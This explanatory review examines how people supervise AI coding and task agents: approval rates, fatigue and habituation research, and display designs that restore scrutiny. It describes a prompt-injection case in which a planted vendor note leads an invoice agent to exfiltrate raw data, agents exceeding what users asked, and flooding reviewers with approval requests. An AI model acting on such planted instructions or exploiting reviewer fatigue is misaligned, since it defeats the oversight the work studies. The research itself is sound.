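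In a survey afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the program contained, and only two could reliably summarise what the first function did. Remembering the number of functions is a poor test of oversight, since a careful reviewer has little reason to do so. Being unable to explain what the code does is more serious, although the study didn't plant bugs or measure how many the engineers would have missed.

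Catalan and colleagues suggest that the amount of text overwhelmed people and that flowcharts, mind maps or speech might hold their attention better, though they didn't test any of these. Their own observations suggest that text alone wasn't the problem, because most of the engineers carefully read the plan, which was also text. The plan was shorter, it appeared before the agent had done the work, and the engineers had to decide whether to accept it. The execution log was long, and they had no decision to make while it scrolled past. A flowchart that grew on the screen at the same speed would have changed the layout but not those other conditions.

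## Why do people approve agent actions without reading them?

Unlike a scrolling log, an approval prompt makes the agent wait until the person answers. Claude Code's manual mode shows one before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. But a person can answer a prompt without reading it, and Anthropic's data suggest that many users do.

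### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is routine, so a high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness on its own. If only 1% of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show growing carelessness either. In March, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which uses an automated check instead of the user to decide on most risky actions, and the people who kept answering prompts may differ from those who switched.

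People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or because seeing it gave them a better idea, but few would refuse a request to run the tests for those reasons. The 39% figure therefore suggests that many users read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Many users have also changed their settings to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same behaviour in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed, and explains that users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of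 prompts per session. These users have decided that the prompts aren't worth the interruption, which is a different problem from inattention.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Approval rates can't show whether people would refuse a request they should refuse. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

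Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to calculate the remaining figures.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little protection beyond the check, since combining their refusals with it would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

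Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic hasn't said how often they refused routine requests. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, and someone who refused that share at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. If the testers also refused 3% of routine requests, d′, the measure of how well they told dangerous requests from routine ones, would fall from 0.93 early in a session to 0.24 late in it. If they refused 1%, the late d′ would be about 0.68. Late in a session, then, the testers may have been close to guessing, or they may still have been noticing some of the danger.

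Anthropic gives no counts for the early and late groups, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. If so, some of the drop would reflect who remained rather than a change in anyone's behaviour.

Anthropic also had an interest in manual review looking bad, because it published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command threatened nothing they owned. A developer might look harder at a request to delete their own work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment used only one style of prompt, so it can't show how much the display contributed.

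Even so, 13.6% would be reassuring only if the figure were very heavily biased. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who commented on the results, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands.

The check does somewhat worse on real mistakes by agents. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The check's advantage in the experiment is only over the way most testers behaved.

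Data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

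### Prompts that give a reader too little to go on

Some people who approve a bad action may have read the whole prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 reports partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks ordinary, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file. The tool and the recipient are allowed, and the file name is unremarkable. The evidence that the request breaks the user's rule appears several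 steps earlier.

In one study, 80 volunteers were split evenly among four kinds of prompt, and each decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The conventional prompt briefly described the action, and the next version added the exact details of the tool call. The log version also showed the user's original instructions and a full history of events. The last version reorganised the facts in the log around a statement of what the action would do, such as that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows".

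| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Participants became slightly more reluctant to approve anything, but their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones (d′) also rose, from about 1.26 with the conventional prompt to 1.60 with the log. People who read a prompt attentively can therefore still seem careless if it leaves out the evidence.

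Comparing the log with the reorganised version is one of the few tests of layout in which both displays contain the same facts. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganised version, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's experiment well, because the dangerous commands there were supposed to be obvious from the prompt. The studies differ more in how often danger appeared. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and people refused 45% of those even with the conventional prompt. In Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people without a software background each approved or refused 18 actions in everyday tasks such as email and travel.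 Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People refused those seven 59.6% of the time and still allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, spending about eight seconds on each action.

These participants distinguished between actions. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, while 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The call counted as a failure because nobody had asked for it, but many people would welcome it. The studies differ in too many other ways to compare these results directly with Anthropic's 13.6%, but they strongly suggest that people can evaluate prompts, and often do when sessions are short and problems are frequent.

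### Attention that fades during a watch

The oldest explanation for missed dangers comes from military radar, where operators became worse at their job as a watch went on. During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. In his results, published in 1948, detection fell by about ten percentage points within the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Klein and Feltmate note in their review that urging people to pay attention made no difference.

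Researchers still disagree about what declines, and three of the explanations date from 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal as time passes. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that people become less able to distinguish signals from everything else. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested, more simply, that people may sometimes stop looking. Someone who looks away for a minute reports neither real signals nor false ones, and in the statistics this can resemble a mixture of the other two effects.

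The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment resembles a vigilance decrement, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, while a double step on Mackworth's clock could be missed by looking away for a moment. Reviewers therefore can't approve a dangerous command because they failed to look at the right moment, but they can approve one because they looked at the button instead of the command. Of the three explanations, Jerison and Pickett's seems to fit best.

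### Dangers that are too rare to expect

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been searching for long. Their participants searched images resembling airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A mobile game about baggage screening later produced an even larger gap. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

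This is partly sensible, because the best threshold for raising an alarm rises as errors become rarer. But people may also be answering too fast to act on what they have seen. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 2007).

| Images containing a target | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
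|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before correcting their answers, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest targets, about as many as the first group. So people had noticed many of the targets they "missed", but had already answered "no target" out of habit after giving that answer hundreds of times.

Later work suggests that this explains only some of the misses. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes evidence that people often miss a target because they stop searching before they have looked at it, which a correction key can't fix. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to mind wandering. Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. Fleck and Mitroff cited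 a study of radiologists that found no significant effect, and they noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, not three. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies in which both radiologists and airport security staff missed more targets when targets were rare.

Approving agent actions is more like the fast laboratory task than like radiology. A user presses the same key dozens of times in a row, and the correct answer is nearly always yes. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous prompt per session, so for anyone who had already answered 50 prompts, fewer than 2% of the prompts were dangerous. Some testers may have realised their mistake a moment after clicking. With a real agent, that helps only if the action can be stopped or undone.

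### Warnings that all look the same

Habituation means that a person responds less to something after encountering it repeatedly. Unlike tiredness, which is a general state, habituation is specific to that thing, so someone who no longer hears a ticking clock will still hear the doorbell.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), recorded brain activity while people viewed computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with each repetition.

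*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked the eyes and scanned the brains of 15 people over five working days. On average, people looked at 9.1 points on each image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. To rule out tiredness, the researchers mixed in unfamiliar pictures of ordinary software. Tiredness alone would have reduced people's response to these pictures just as much.

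A person who recognises a warning has less need to reread it, so fewer glances don't necessarily mean worse decisions. The researchers therefore also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. Even with so few warnings, people heeded them less as the weeks went by, though the decline was slower when the warnings changed in appearance.

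The warnings in the brain-scanning experiments repeated the same text, whereas each agent permission prompt has a new command inside a familiar frame. Habituation to the frame would matter only if it stopped people from noticing the new command. A 2013 experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, suggests that it can. The researchers showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its message, and only 14% of people noticed immediately. A year later, the same group found that showing a dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed a change by a factor of three.

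Vance and colleagues criticise earlier laboratory studies for showing people unrealistically many warnings in a short time. That criticism is weaker for coding agents, whose users may face dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day.

### Doctors who override alerts

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the computer may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. A 2006 research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

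Many of these overrides were good decisions. In a 2014 study of more than 150,000 alerts to outpatient clinicians, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that the clinicians overrode about half. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of those appropriate. An alert may, for example, concern a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years. Like Anthropic's 97%, an override rate doesn't show how many of the decisions were wrong.

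In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied why people ignore alerts, using records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But their response to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over time, although simple habituation would predict a decline, and their overall workload had no clear effect. Clinicians seem to have accepted fewer reminders because so many contained nothing new.

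Drug alerts are an imperfect comparison for agent permission prompts because the two have different triggers. A drug alert appears when the software detects a possible problem, so overriding it means dismissing a warning. Most permission prompts appear when the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, whether or not anything is wrong, so users have even less reason to expect that a particular prompt matters.

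### Fatigue, habituation or economy of effort

People often call all of this "approval fatigue", but the term covers at least three explanations that call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Why people stop reading | What should make them read again |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Long effort has worn down their attention | A rest or a shorter session |
| Habituation | The prompt looks like many they have seen | A prompt that looks different |
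| Economy of effort | Reading costs more than it is likely to save | Higher stakes, fewer pointless prompts or quicker reading |

Approving prompts without reading them to save effort can be rational. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and careful reading catches 80% of the harmful ones. A user would then read 1,250 prompts, which takes about three and a half hours, for each harmful action prevented. That time is well spent if the harm is a deleted customer database, but not if the typical harm is a scratch file that takes a minute to recreate. Users have to decide whether to read a prompt before they know which kind of harm is at stake.

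People may also avoid the effort of reading without calculating whether it's worthwhile. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that software practitioners may approve repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving, so a tool shouldn't treat a string of approvals as a sign of growing trust.

Fatigue doesn't explain the results of Anthropic's experiment very well. If testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, they let 83% through before the session could have tired them much. The later decline added only 12 percentage points, so most of the failure needs a different explanation. Testers may have brought habits from previous work with similar tools, or they may have seen little point in guarding a test environment.

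The later decline is consistent with all three explanations. Fifty harmless prompts would tire a person and make the prompt more familiar, but they would also be reasonable evidence that the next prompt is harmless. Users' choice of rules and bypass modes is easier to explain, since someone who turns prompts off in advance is saving effort. The 39% rejection rate for plans is evidence against a general loss of attention. It doesn't help distinguish habituation from saving effort, because plans look different from permission prompts and there is also more to gain from reading them.

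Ting Yan's study suggests that showing people fewer prompts may not solve the problem. Another group of 35 participants first set rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. These rules reduced the average number of prompts they saw from 18 to 10.9, but when they were asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

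This comparison has two weaknesses. First, people who chose "never" for a category didn't see those prompts, which removes some likely refusals. The pattern remains, though, if one counts every such action, including those that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, with 60% going ahead in the group with rules. Second, recruitment for that group continued after random assignment had ended. If the result is right, neither tiredness nor the number of prompts explains it. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that they had already done their share of protecting themselves, but the study didn't test that.

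An experiment could separate the explanations by showing people the same dangerous command after 50 routine prompts. Some would see it after a break, some in a prompt with an unfamiliar design, and some after learning they would lose money for approving something harmful. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with agents.

### What a uniform appearance contributes

Permission prompts usually share one design, so a request to list some files looks much like a request to delete them. This could encourage careless approval, because reviewers have to read every prompt to find out which ones deserve attention. As they get used to harmless prompts, they may also pay less attention to dangerous ones.

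Psychologists call such spreading "generalisation". Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, argue that people may already be habituated to a security warning they have never seen, because software guidelines tell designers to make all messages look alike. They add that people learn a routine for dismissing messages, such as clicking a button in the usual corner, and may apply it to a new warning. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper proposes an experiment and doesn't report results.

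The best evidence from actual use is an older study, *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), which varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They had apparently learned from years of licence agreements to click "accept" so they could get on with their work. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The study shows that a familiar form encourages automatic consent, but it doesn't show how many dangers people would miss as a result, because neither answer was wrong.

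A uniform appearance also helps people know where to find the command, folder or recipient. Moving these details around between prompts would slow down the people who do read them.

The same concern may apply to finished traces. In a list of 59 tool-call cards with the same shape, colour and tick, the card with "page 1 of 2" hidden inside it looks like all the others. Paragraphs can be uniform too, for example when an agent begins every sentence with "I then". The research on warnings suggests that a reader would pay less attention to the fortieth card than to the fourth, but those studies used warnings that interrupt people, and nobody has tested whether rows in a trace have the same effect.

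## Which changes to the display restore scrutiny, and at what cost?

If prompts and steps that all look alike encourage careless approval, one remedy is to vary how they look. Designers can also plant errors, have reviewers make their own judgment first, make checking easier or ask for fewer approvals. Researchers have tested some of these remedies with agents, but several come from research on other tasks.

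| Remedy | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Warnings that change in appearance | Computer security warnings |
| Planted errors with feedback | Visual search, and programming with an agent |
| Judging before seeing the AI's advice | Choosing ingredients for meals |
| Easier checking | Mazes |
| Sources and visible contradictions | Factual questions |
| Checkpoints during a run | Agent runs |
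| Reviewing the plan | Agent plans and runs |
| Check-ins that adapt to the user | Simulated decisions, without human reviewers |

### Warnings that change in appearance

A polymorphic warning looks different each time, so people have less chance to get used to it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tested such warnings in two experiments, one using brain scans and one tracking mouse movements, and found that people habituated to them less than to conventional warnings. This fits the slower decline that Vance and colleagues saw with changing warnings on phones.

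A new colour may make someone look at an agent's permission prompt, but it doesn't show which part of the command matters. In their 2013 experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues directed attention to the important text by temporarily blocking the risky choice. People who had grown used to a dialog were then two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. An agent's prompt could similarly require the user to type a folder's name before the agent deletes it. If that takes five seconds, 100 prompts add more than eight minutes, so it makes sense only for actions that are hard to undo.

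Software would then have to decide which actions should get the special design. If Anthropic's automated check chose the design of each prompt, the dangerous commands it misses would appear in the ordinary design, and users might learn to treat that design as safe.

### Planted errors

Airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real threats seldom provide. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to shift that threshold had failed.

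The closest evidence with agents comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants improved after they saw their earlier results. Nobody has tested planting errors in a long series of mostly sound traces.

Planting errors adds little reading. If one real trace in 100 is flawed, adding ten flawed traces to every 100 real ones raises the prevalence of flaws to 10%. The bigger drawback may be false alarms. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.81, as with display A in the earlier example, and 20 times as much at stake on flawed traces as on sound ones. If the reviewer moved from the best threshold for 1% prevalence to the best one for 10%, they would catch about four more of the ten errors in 1,000 real traces but raise about 280 more false alarms.

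That is a poor trade for a reviewer whose threshold was already right. Planted errors make more sense for reviewers who have stopped reading, because the errors give them a reason to look. They also let an organisation estimate each reviewer's detection rate. In approval prompts, the planted command must do nothing if the user accepts it.

### Making people judge first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement so that a person has to think before deciding. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

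| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |

People with cognitive forcing followed fewer wrong suggestions but were no more accurate overall. They still did much worse than people without any AI on meals where the AI was wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, their accuracy was about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once, so cognitive forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

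Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they were using designs they liked and trusted less, so a company that chose its display by user ratings might reject the most useful one. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

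Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly at choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute when the AI was wrong, while others didn't. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone, so the evidence for unequal benefits depends on the measure.

Reviewers often can't form their own judgment before seeing an agent's work without doing the task themselves, which defeats the purpose of delegating it. Asking them for a rough expectation takes less effort. A reviewer who writes "about 80 invoices" before opening the trace has a reason to question a result based on 50. Another option is to hide the agent's summary and ticks until the reviewer has looked at the tool outputs. No experiment has tested either option with agents. A 30-second wait before each step would be impractical because it would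 add about half an hour to a review of 59 tool calls.

### Making a check easier

A better display can make checking easier, rather than making approval harder as cognitive forcing does. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it saves a lot of effort.

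In one experiment, people solved mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions if they saw the path drawn on the maze than if they saw only the suggested exit. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong. In smaller mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference.

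Another group received the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people who saw no path. A maze is a spatial task, though, and following dozens of written directions across a grid is hard. Cognitive fit theory would predict this result, but it doesn't imply that a drawing is also better than text for noticing "page 1 of 2".

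People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This supports the view that people who approve without checking do so partly to save effort.

In a small follow-up, the display coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who used this display accepted a wrong suggestion. However, software that can colour the illegal part of a path has already detected that the answer is wrong, so it could reject the answer without a human reviewer.

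### Explanations that allow verification

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more strictly, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare the drawn maze path to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a solution quick to check even if it was slow to find. By contrast, highlighting the words that influenced an AI's verdict shows how the AI reached it but not whether it is right.

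They support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, which records whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. The tasks also differed in many other ways. Their argument is still useful for agent traces because it distinguishes a plausible process from a checkable result. "I searched the March invoices and added them up" describes a process, while "page 2 of 2, 83 records" is evidence that the agent retrieved all the invoices.

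Verification can also confirm an answer without being able to rule it out. If the suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the suggested exit may still be right. Likewise, a broken link in a trace shows that a claim lacks support, but the claim may still be true.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Showing sources is one way to let reviewers check claims. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions along with a fictional AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

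Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Sources made them less likely to accept incorrect answers and more likely to accept correct ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants could open the sources but were not supposed to search the web themselves, so the links may have had a larger effect than they would in ordinary use.

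People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. That evidence is weaker because the contradictions arose naturally in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions. In 11 cases, they reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. But people who checked sources still accepted a wrong answer in four of 30 cases. In the main experiment, sources also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

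Kim and colleagues suggest drawing attention to inconsistencies as well as providing sources. For an agent, the equivalent of a source is the tool output or web page behind a claim. A trace display could place a claim next to the output that contradicts it.

### The invoice total again

A better step list for the invoice agent would put the tool's own output next to the agent's label.

| Agent's label | Tool's output |
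|---|---|
| Retrieved March invoices | Page 1 of 2, 50 records |
| Added the amounts | 50 amounts, $38,410 |
| Reported the total | $38,410 |

This applies Wickens and Carswell's proximity compatibility principle, because the reviewer needs both pieces of information for the same judgement. It also makes the check easier and gives the reviewer evidence the agent didn't write. The reviewer no longer has to suspect a problem before opening a card.

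This version also drops the green ticks. It could say "call succeeded" instead, although even that might reassure people more than it should.

If the extra text takes two seconds per call to read, a run of 59 calls takes about two minutes longer to review. Designers also have to choose which fields to show, since displaying all 50 records would make the page numbers hard to find. Page counts, record counts and date ranges seem like good choices for retrieval tools, but other tools would need different fields.

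Some reviewers would still miss the mismatch, and others would raise false alarms. For example, they might flag an agent for stopping at page 1 of 2 when the user had asked for only the five latest invoices and page 1 was enough. Software could flag unread pages automatically, but it would raise false alarms in the same cases.

Nobody has tested this exact display. The closest evidence is Hossain and colleagues' inconclusive result with a reorganised prompt. A display that looks more helpful can fail. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a checklist of requirements and assumptions, people did not find more errors, but they felt surer when they missed one.

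### Asking at better times

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that asking for too many approvals can make an agent less safe. It also warns that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. But if the agent asks for approval only at the end, it may build on an early mistake for the rest of the run.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents and saw a recurring pattern in which people checked the result, looked for the faulty step, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. They then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, given how long each stage takes and how often the agent makes mistakes.

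Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They took an average of 229 seconds per task with the model's checkpoints, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to consider, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints.

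This is good evidence that checkpoints can save time with an unreliable agent. The simulated agents had about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without a mistake, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. Many current agents are more reliable, so they would need fewer checkpoints, and the checkpoints would save less time. When errors are rare, people also have more reason to click through checkpoints without looking, which this experiment wasn't designed to measure.

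### Reviewing the plan

A plan is short and arrives before the agent has done any damage, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in planning improves their judgement. In the study, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The agent planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

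Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed. Participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted each kind about 13% of the time, so they were no better than chance at telling them apart. However, the good and flawed plans belonged to different tasks.

Letting people edit the plan didn't make their trust better calibrated. In a currency task, where the agent had put two transactions into one step and always missed one of them, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also made good plans worse. In a task about setting an alarm, editing lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

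The measure of calibrated trust has a weakness, because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. One plan for paying a credit card bill was imperfect, but the agent completed the task correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust, since the original plan never worked and at most 20% of the people who couldn't edit it distrusted it.

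A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result either, because the agent can make mistakes later that a review of the plan can't catch. In a travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 6% of fully automatic runs and in 23% of runs where people could correct its actions but not its plan.

### Check-ins that adapt to the user

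Another approach is to learn when each person wants to be involved. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but few wanted to supervise constantly. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The coding agent Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as never editing a certain folder. It then scores each action using 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig proceeds silently, proceeds and adds a line to the summary, or stops to ask.

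In a test with 11 actions and an invented cautious developer, a language model labeled four actions as needing a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written as rules, asked about only two of the four. For an invented permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still asked four times and Claude Code never did.

Shukla and colleagues argue that missing a necessary check-in is worse than adding an unnecessary one, which they say takes about two seconds. Two seconds is hardly enough time to review a change to a program, though it may be enough to press a button.

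The test also involved no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people catch more mistakes when Hedwig checks in less often. A more serious concern is that Hedwig learns partly from approvals. In the test, it treated approval of at least 90% of actions as a sign that a developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code users as a group exceed that rate, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A system that treats careless approvals as trust would check in less often with the people who read least. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which could help if it can distinguish developers who read the changes from those who only wait before approving them.

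### Preventing mistakes and correcting them

Chen and colleagues compared four oversight strategies on live websites. The strategies differed in how people and agents divided the work and how closely people were involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much. No strategy was best on every rating, and trust differed most clearly between situations.

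Both effects matter because the share of runs that end with an uncorrected problem is the share in which a problem occurs multiplied by the share of those problems that people fail to correct. Suppose problems occur in 20% of runs and people correct 30% of those problems, which leaves an uncorrected problem in 14% of runs. Halving the number of problems would reduce this to 7% if the correction rate stayed the same. Doubling the correction rate instead would reduce it to 8%.

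Interviews and comments from the participants suggested that people needed both the controls to intervene and the ability to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. A plan that tells the invoice agent to fetch every page may prevent the mistake, but if the agent stops early anyway, the reviewer still needs to see "page 1 of 2" before approving the total.
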